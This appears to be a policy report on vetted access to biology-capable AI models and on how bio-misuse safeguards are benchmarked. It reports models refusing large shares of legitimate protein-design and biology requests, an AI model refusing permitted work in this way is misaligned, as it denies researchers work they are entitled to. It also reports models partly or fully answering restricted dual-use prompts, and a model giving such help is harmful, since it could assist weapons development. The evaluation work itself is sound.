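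OpenAI's contract also refers to separation of duties as a protection for people with special privileges. The person who approves new users shouldn't also review their activity, since one insider could then approve an accomplice and clear the resulting alerts. A large drug company can easily divide these jobs, but in a laboratory of three, the principal investigator may have to do both.

Stolen credentials are a more ordinary problem and may be more common. An approved account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one because fewer of its requests are blocked. Fast reporting limits the damage, but the 24-hour reporting deadline in OpenAI's contract is of little use until somebody suspects a theft. Requiring a physical security key at login, or limiting access to the institution's own computers, would protect accounts earlier. Neither would stop an insider, who already has the key and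 access to those computers.

### When the project ends

An approval can easily outlast the reason for it. A grant may run out, a student may graduate, or a laboratory may switch from vaccines to other research, but the account still works and is still marked as verified.

Renewal dates limit how long researchers keep access after their projects end. If projects end at random times, annual renewal leaves an average of six months of unneeded access. Quarterly renewal reduces the average to about six weeks, but the institution and the provider have to do four times as many reviews. A provider could limit the extra reviews by renewing access for the most sensitive work every few months and for everything else once a year.

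OpenAI relies partly on institutions to report changes, and their contract makes failure to update the application a serious breach. But forgetting has no immediate consequences, and a researcher who has left is the least likely to fill in the form. Linking access to the institution's staff records would end a researcher's access automatically when they left, though it wouldn't detect someone who stayed and changed projects.

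Providers can also extend old approvals for convenience. Help Net Security reports that when Anthropic reorganised its cybersecurity programme, members of its earlier Project Glasswing moved into the top tier without a new review for the models they already used. This let defenders continue important work without interruption, but it also applied an old approval to a new set of permissions. Doing the same in biology would be riskier if the new tier allowed more than the old one.

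### Legitimate institutions, hazardous work

The chikungunya case in Anthropic's threat report involved a military research institute. Checking registration and qualifications would only have confirmed that the institute and its scientists were real. Verification can identify impostors, but it can't determine whether a real institution should do a particular experiment.

A legitimate purpose doesn't guarantee that research is safe either. A sincere vaccine researcher may create knowledge or material that others could use to cause harm, without breaking a rule or lying on a form.

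Providers deal with part of this by keeping some blocks for everyone. OpenAI's special access programme still refuses help associated with weapons, and Anthropic's Red Team tier still blocks the deployment of ransomware. These blocks don't depend on how well the provider chose its users. But they don't cover most of the difficult cases, which involve research with both a good purpose and a serious risk. For those, the provider has to rely on somebody's judgement of the project.

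An institution's biosafety committee, which reviews proposed experiments for hazards, is the obvious source of that judgement. Its members know the laboratory, the staff and the exact protocol, which a model provider can't easily learn about. A provider could ask for the committee's approval and grant access only for the approved work.

A biosafety committee mainly considers whether staff can do an experiment without infecting themselves or letting a microbe escape, rather than whether the results could help someone make a weapon. The committee also belongs to the institution that wants to do the research, so its approval is useful evidence only where the institution itself deserves some trust. A committee at a state laboratory with a secret weapons programme would presumably approve the programme's work.

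### Who is left out

Because these programmes mostly approve organisations, they favour people who belong to one. A retired virologist, a student between degrees or a patient's parent who studies a rare disease may have a good reason to ask a question but nobody to vouch for them. The forum post *Mythos the rise of AGI* bluntly argues that biology shouldn't be limited to companies that can pay for it.

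The price of the model is probably the smaller obstacle. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, so an analysis with 5 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens would cost $60. Many small laboratories could afford that, but they would find it much harder to provide an insider-threat lead, regular access reviews and a lawyer to read the compensation clause.

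Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a special team plan for principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions, who can then add the researchers in their laboratories. Any researcher can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Both offers make Claude cheaper, but biologists who use them still face the restrictions on biology unless Anthropic lifts them separately.

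A grant programme is a better model for small groups. In *Rare disease research grants*, Anthropic told applicants that projects likely to run into the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. The company would then review a single project, which is narrower and more manageable than approving an entire institution. Applications closed in August 2026 and exemptions were not guaranteed, so the programme is a precedent but not yet a dependable route.

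Anthropic's cybersecurity programme also accepts some individuals at its lowest tier if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. A biologist could offer a publication record, a reference from an institution and evidence of past biosafety approvals. These credentials would help experienced scientists more than newcomers. They would also be weaker evidence than a record of reporting vulnerabilities, because a published paper shows skill but not how someone handled dangerous information.

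Access also depends on where researchers work. GPT-Rosalind was available only in the United States for its first five months, and in September 2026 no foreign organisations were using Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Scientists in poorer countries often work on diseases that kill many people there, and they may have no institution whose paperwork an American company would recognise. A provider that accepts only familiar universities will tend to turn these scientists away even after it allows applications from every country.

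Excluded researchers can still use the generally available models, which answer many biology questions and pass others to a weaker model. OpenAI also offers everyone a free plug-in that connects its mainline models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. This may be enough for a student learning genetics, but a small company competing with a large one to develop the same drug can be at a disadvantage if only the small company's questions are refused.

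The exclusion may also harm security if frustrated scientists turn to resellers or to models with no safeguards. The provider then can't monitor them, and determined misusers can turn to the same alternatives. This doesn't justify approving every applicant, but a slow or arbitrary application process can reduce safety as well as fairness.

### Gatekeepers with laboratories of their own

A company that decides which laboratories get the best tools may want to compete with those laboratories. According to *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. It had already announced plans for early drug research on diseases that traditional companies find financially unattractive. It has also put the chief executive of the drug company Novartis on its board and reportedly bought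 the biotechnology startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock.

The conflict of interest exists even though there is no evidence that Anthropic has used its vetting to hold back a competitor. A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. But applications describe an applicant's research plans, and the monitoring may collect unpublished results, so a rival drug developer could reasonably worry about both even if Anthropic's staff behave perfectly.

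Anthropic could reduce the worry by keeping its drug researchers away from applications and stored conversations, and by letting an outside auditor confirm the separation. Monitoring within the customer's own storage also helps, because Anthropic then receives alerts but not the research. But applicants Anthropic turns down would still have to trust that it did so for safety reasons.

OpenAI's contract creates a similar difficulty, though no laboratory is involved. It lets the company suspend an institution at its sole discretion. This makes sense in an emergency, when waiting for proof could be dangerous, but less sense a month later, when the company could give its reasons to an independent reviewer and let the institution respond.

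### Who should do the vetting

Governments already take part, as the US government does in Anthropic's programme. Officials can draw on intelligence about weapons programmes that no company has, and they can answer to courts and voters for their decisions. In principle, they could also apply the same standard to every provider.

The June block shows the risk of relying on governments, because every user lost access to the models over an objection to foreign users. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government approved it. A government will naturally give weight to its national interest, so a British or Kenyan vaccine laboratory may rank below an American one that poses more risk.

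The anonymous biologist who wrote for Cremieux fears that Anthropic's public warnings will invite "onerous government overreach" and hinder useful research. That is a fair objection to a licensing system that covers every biology question. It is a weaker objection to vetting for a small set of sensitive abilities, where the alternative is a private company making the same decision with fewer rules.

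Government expertise could help even if officials don't approve individual users. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the testing organisation SecureBio calls for federal action to build "biosecurity assurance infrastructure", mainly to get early warning of dangerous abilities in new models. The same specialists could also write the standards that applicants must meet, so that each provider doesn't have to invent its own.

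Independent bodies could also have a role in deciding who may use the model. MCNAIR points out that Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess risks such as autonomy, but disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological risks. It calls for independent checks on the company's claims about those risks. The same argument applies equally to access, since Anthropic decides both how dangerous the model is and who may use it, and has a commercial interest in both decisions.

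An independent body could verify an institution once and let several providers rely on the result. A laboratory would apply once, and a withdrawn approval would take effect at every provider on the same day. Mistakes would also apply at every provider, so a wrongly rejected institution would have no other provider to turn to. The body would need a quick appeal process from the start and enough staff from outside the wealthiest countries to recognise good laboratories with unfamiliar names.

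Three parties could sensibly share the work of deciding on access. An outside body could confirm the institution, its biosafety oversight and its security, and the institution could confirm who is working on which project. The provider would still choose which answers each approval unlocks, because it knows its own models best, and would continue to watch for misuse. No single party would control the whole decision, and an insider at one would have a harder time getting a dangerous project past the other two.

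## How the safeguards are measured

People who decide on access to a model need to know how well its safeguards work. A common measure is the share of harmful requests that a system refuses, but a system that refuses everything scores 100%.

### Counting both errors

Suppose two systems each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 legitimate ones. System A refuses 96 of the harmful requests and 80 of the legitimate ones, while system B refuses 85 and 5. A test that used only harmful requests would rank A first, but B distinguishes harmful from legitimate requests far better. It answers 75 more legitimate requests than A and only 11 more harmful ones.

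A fair comparison needs both the refusal rate on harmful requests, *R*ₕ, and the refusal rate on legitimate ones, *R*ₗ. Statisticians call the gap between them Youden's *J*:

*J* = *R*ₕ − *R*ₗ.

A perfect system scores 1, and one that refuses everything, nothing or a random half of all requests scores 0. Here A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.80. Mahato used the same kind of gap to compare controllers.

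The gap gives both errors equal weight, which a developer may not want to do. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false positive, A is the better system whenever

0.11 × *p* × *M* > 0.75 × (1 − *p*) × *F*,

or when *p* × *M* is more than about seven times (1 − *p*) × *F*. A developer that fears a catastrophe could reasonably choose A, so anyone comparing systems needs both rates as well as the gap.

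### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts in May 2026. The prompts form 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set ask for the same task, such as designing a binder, and only the target protein and its risk classification are meant to differ. In the benign version, the target is an ordinary human protein. In the borderline version, it comes from a microbe that requires a high-security laboratory or that the World Health Organization treats as a priority. In the dual-use version, it is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Official lists and database labels determine which version a target belongs to, so nobody judged each prompt's risk separately.

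Each model received every prompt five times, with a short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant. A panel of language models graded the answers by majority vote, and none graded a model from its own company. The grades, from most to least compliant, were full compliance, partial compliance, deflection, and refusal, with a separate grade for unusable answers.

The paper is inconsistent about which grades count as a refusal. Its published rates match outright refusals plus deflections, but its methods section defines refusals as outright refusals plus unusable answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the choice of definition changes the dual-use refusal rate from 17% to 9%.

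| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Gap (*J*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of the 19 models but only the 13th-largest gap, because it refused almost everything regardless of the target. Grok 4.20 had the seventh-highest refusal rate and the largest gap. With only 47 prompts in each tier, its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.677, could easily be due to chance, but its lead over Kimi is far too large to be.

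Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the gap fell by about two-thirds. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, 21 of them benign, and no prompt moved the other way. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration, not a safety improvement. The change was clearly bad for protein designers. However, Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the benchmark couldn't show an improvement on those prompts, and it didn't test resistance to jailbreaks.

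A yes-or-no measure of refusal also misses partial help. Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial answers to at least 10% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64.3%. Weidener and colleagues haven't yet analysed the content of these answers, which could range from a full procedure with a disclaimer to harmless background.

### What the gap depends on

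The ranking also changes with the choice of harmful prompts. RefusalBench counts a refusal of its dual-use prompts as a success, although they describe legitimate research. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote. Wintermute and colleagues put a similar request, for short proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, among their Routine tasks, so they count a refusal as an error.

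RefusalBench has a separate set of 15 prompts that ask openly for harmful results and mention no protective purpose. Seven models refused all 15 every time. When these replace the matched harmful prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap rises from 0.132 to 0.922, which moves it from eighth place to second. Weidener and colleagues prefer the matched prompts because they are harder to tell apart. But a model that helps with research on toxins and refuses open requests for harm may be what many vaccine developers want.

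The matched prompts have another weakness as a test of context-aware safeguards. The benign and dual-use versions name different targets, so a keyword filter that contained every listed organism and toxin could score a perfect 1. Weidener and colleagues checked that the versions had similar lengths and shared their technical vocabulary, but the names still differ. A large gap on RefusalBench therefore doesn't show that a system understands why someone is asking.

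Anthropic's four Claude models seem to respond to the kind of task as well as the target, rather than to a list of keywords. Even when the target was a harmless human protein, they refused 83.6% of enzyme-design requests but only 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure. Weidener and colleagues didn't reword the prompts, so the vocabulary of each task could still explain part of the difference.

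### BioTIER

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) relies on expert judgement instead of official lists. The benchmark, which SecureBio published in July 2026, sorts 542 prompts into three sets and recommends who should get an answer to each.

| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
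| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand. Every prompt went through three rounds of review and needed the reviewers' consensus. Language models then checked the collection for gaps, and the experts wrote more prompts to fill them. Some prompts deliberately name no organism, so a system can't detect the danger from a name. Marshall and colleagues concede that the experts' decisions about risk were partly subjective.

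The team tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. Each model received every prompt ten times, with no earlier conversation. A provider-side block counted as a refusal, and three language models judged the remaining answers. An answer counted as compliance if it supplied what the user had asked for, even with warnings, and as a refusal if it offered only general information instead.

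Refusal rates on the two restricted sets ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, but it also refused 23.7% of the permitted prompts, while most models refused under 2% of them. Every open-weight model refused less than half of the restricted prompts.

A single theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted prompts that the four strictest models, all from Anthropic, wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. Marshall and colleagues withhold its name for safety.

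Counting both errors changes the ranking here too. Grok 4.20 refused only 80.2% of the restricted prompts, but it refused fewer than 5% of the permitted ones, so its gap is at least 0.75, compared with about 0.73 for Sonnet 4.6.

Grok lost its small lead when the team retested four models on 2 July. It refused only 68.0% of the restricted prompts, which made its gap smaller than Sonnet's earlier one. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on restricted prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 45.5% to 73.5% and Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. For all four models, the refusal rate on permitted prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points.

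Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July came from a provider-side filter, while none did in the first run. Google could evidently make the service much stricter on dangerous questions without blocking many more of the harmless ones in the benchmark.

The least restrictive model answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, which limits how much protection one company's strict policy can offer. But BioTIER doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or useful. Marshall and colleagues treat a model's compliance as an upper limit on the information a user could get, since a weaker model may answer readily but incorrectly.

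### Where the two benchmarks disagree

RefusalBench and BioTIER give very different impressions of some models.

| Model | Benign refused, RefusalBench | Permitted refused, BioTIER | Dual-use refused, RefusalBench | Restricted refused, BioTIER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% | 100% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | About 2% or less | 87.7% | 67.2% |
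| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 2% to 5% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | About 2% or less | 95.3% | Under 30% |

The figures for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 probably differ because the benchmarks use different kinds of legitimate question. RefusalBench contains requests for detailed protein-design plans, which a professional might need. BioTIER's permitted prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual. GPT-5.5 could therefore be nearly ideal for a student and very frustrating for a protein designer. Marshall and colleagues call the over-refusal of benign prompts "a minority failure mode", which is true of their benchmark's questions but may not be of laboratory work.

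Differences between BioTIER's prompt sets could also make some systems look better than they are. If dangerous prompts tend to be longer and more practical than harmless ones, a filter can do fairly well by responding to length and detail. RefusalBench avoids this by matching the prompts, but the matching makes the target's name too informative.

Kimi's results are harder to explain, because it refused nearly everything on one benchmark and little on the other. The difference could come from the tasks, the grading, the date of testing or the service the researchers used to access the model. Neither paper distinguishes between these explanations.

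The benchmarks also differ on what a system should refuse. RefusalBench treats a request as dual-use if its target is on a list, and it counts refusal as correct for every user. BioTIER classifies questions by what they ask for, so general questions about virology, or even about biological weapons, can belong in the permitted set. For questions in its middle set, the right response depends on whether the provider has verified the user.

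### A proposed reporting standard

Developers could make such results easier to compare by reporting them in the same way. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026 by a research organisation for AI governance, makes seven recommendations under four principles:

- Developers should report results on shared benchmarks, with a breakdown by type of biological risk and the false-positive rate on benign prompts. They should also report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
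- They should report on each major deployment configuration separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers.
- They should specify how safeguards must strengthen as uplift grows within a capability tier, and how they reassess the safeguards after new findings.
- As models become more capable in science, they should introduce trusted access for vetted researchers, with extra oversight wherever they relax the model's restrictions.

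Shared benchmarks would make it easier to reconcile OpenAI's recall figure for its GPT-5.6 biology monitor with SecureBio's much lower refusal rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reporting each configuration separately matters because the same version of a model can behave differently on different platforms. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's own app, which gives the model safety instructions, than through the API without such instructions.

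Weidener and colleagues also tested how instructions affect refusals, using five models and 36 of their prompts. Across four alternatives to the original instruction, the overall refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points. The other three models varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mainly because they refused far more when told to refuse if in doubt. When one alternative described the user as a credentialed researcher, the Claude models still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt, as they should if a typed claim isn't enough to unlock anything.

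The third principle addresses a weakness in the rating scales. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 High in biology, and a model can become considerably more capable within that level. Reassessment is also necessary when a model's name hasn't changed, since BioTIER's May figures were badly out of date for three of the four models retested in July.

Other proposals deal with evaluations more generally. For *STREAM* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts on how developers should report tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers how to report uplift studies, red-teaming and benchmarks. A model's performance on such tests does not show how strong its safeguards are, so safeguards need separate results.

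GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine several kinds of evidence into one judgement about a deployment. A regulator would find one level easier to use than a long table. But if the level left out false positives, a developer could raise it by blocking more legitimate biology questions.

### Tests that use whole conversations

RefusalBench and BioTIER use single questions, so they can't measure whether a safeguard works better when it has access to earlier messages. The multi-turn biology tests published in 2026 are small, and most count only one kind of error.

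*A Blind Spot in Alignment* tested a memoryless classifier on 90 conversations, 30 for each of three ways harmful intent can emerge. First-turn detection was lowest in the group whose opening messages were harmless, as one would expect. But all 90 conversations were harmful, so a classifier that flagged every message would have scored 100% on the first turn.

Das and colleagues built BioRisk-5, a benchmark that covers four risk categories, from diagnostics to the modification of organisms. It measures how often multi-turn attacks succeed, but the early results for their scanner don't include a false-positive rate.

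Tang did count both errors, using synthetic conversations. GPT-5.4 has a gap of about 0.96 on that test, compared with 0.29 for Tang's prototype. This test is more informative than the other two, but synthetic data can't show how either system would treat real biologists.

The large developers run their own multi-turn tests. Anthropic says Opus 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 over several turns, although its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, including in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context. Both claims cover harmful requests in general, so they provide little evidence about biology.

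A better biology test would pair each harmful conversation with a legitimate one on the same subject that ends with the same question. It would record when the system intervened and how much information the model had already given. A safeguard that used the context well would treat the final question differently in the two conversations.

### Accounts and verified users

Benchmarks that score each answer separately do not measure account-level enforcement. A provider that suspends an account after three dangerous requests gets the same score as one that never suspends anyone. To measure enforcement, testers would need simulated accounts with realistic histories. They could then count how many harmful answers an abusive account gets before the provider acts, and how many legitimate accounts the provider suspends.

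The mix of questions would also have to be realistic. BioTIER's restricted sets make up 73% of its prompts, but real misuse is so rare that even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people.

Model versions for verified users need a separate score, because the correct response to a prompt can depend on whether the user is verified. Suppose a provider follows BioTIER's recommendations exactly and gives verified researchers a version that answers every prompt in the middle set and refuses every prompt in the most dangerous set. That version would make no mistakes, but it would refuse only 249 of the 398 restricted prompts (62.6%) and so fall well below Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the public ranking.

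GovAI acknowledges that today's evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model and leave out parts of the wider system, including access controls and monitoring after release. A benchmark score may therefore underestimate a provider with good enforcement or overestimate one that never checks what its approved users do.

### The harm prevented

A refusal prevents harm only if the user would otherwise have received useful help and couldn't easily get it elsewhere. One way to estimate the effect is to compare how well people perform with and without the safeguards:

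uplift prevented = performance with the unguarded model − performance with the guarded model.

A trial could measure this by giving each version to a different group and limiting a third group to the internet. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show how much uplift remains.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) comes fairly close. In silico work is done on a computer, so the study involved no laboratory experiments. According to Scale AI's account of the study, the participants were non-experts with a background in either science and programming or the humanities. They worked on ten tasks, such as virology troubleshooting, from eight benchmark collections. One group had only internet search, and the other could use several frontier models.

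The group with the models did consistently better and often reached expert level. The paper also concludes that safeguards "failed to meaningfully impede" the novices. This is a serious problem for refusal rates as a measure, since people may still be able to finish the task when safeguards block some of their questions. But the study had no group with unguarded models, so it can't show how much the safeguards reduced performance. It also came out in February 2026, before several stricter safeguards were introduced later that year.

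According to the paper, a refusal was often less effective than a plausible but wrong answer. That may be true for someone trying to cause harm, but a false answer would also mislead any legitimate user the system had misjudged.

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes safeguard tests and uplift studies from measurements of biological risk. A safeguard test measures how well certain controls worked in one configuration, and an uplift study measures how a model changed people's performance under certain conditions. To infer a change in risk from either, evaluators also need evidence about who might attempt an attack, which obstacles hold them back and whether the model removes one of those obstacles.

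### Secret test questions

The questions that best test a biology safeguard often should not be published. Together, they would reveal what experts consider most dangerous to someone intent on misuse, and naming BioTIER's blind spot would reveal a subject on which most models still give answers. Developers could also train their models on the published questions, which would raise scores without making the models better at judging new ones.

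SecureBio gives BioTIER only to developers and verified researchers who request it, and withholds some prompts so that it can detect whether a model was trained on the others. RefusalBench publishes its 141 main prompts but withholds the 15 openly harmful ones, publishing only a hash of each, which is a code that changes if anyone alters the text. A researcher who gets a prompt through an approved route can use the hash to confirm that it is the original.

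Keeping a benchmark's prompts private makes its mistakes harder to find. Anyone can check how RefusalBench's tiers differ, because its main prompts are public, but only the approved group can check whether BioTIER's dangerous prompts share a similar giveaway or whether its experts put a harmless question in the wrong set. The anonymous biologist who examined Anthropic's BioMysteryBench, a public benchmark, reported errors of this kind. Several AI companies also helped pay for BioTIER's development. Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no role in the prompts or the analysis, but outsiders can't verify this from the prompts.

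NTI's working group brings together evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Even in private meetings, its members may discuss only public information and may not share exact prompts or known weaknesses in a model. These rules make it easier for people from rival countries to take part. However, the group can compare only published methods, so it can't examine two secret tests to find out why they give different results for the same model.

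Outside experts could check a secret benchmark without making it public. They could sort a random sample of its prompts without knowing the official categories, and the benchmark's owner could publish how often they agreed. SecureBio could also release part of its permitted set, which it says poses no direct risk, and write new prompts to replace the released ones, since developers could train on them.
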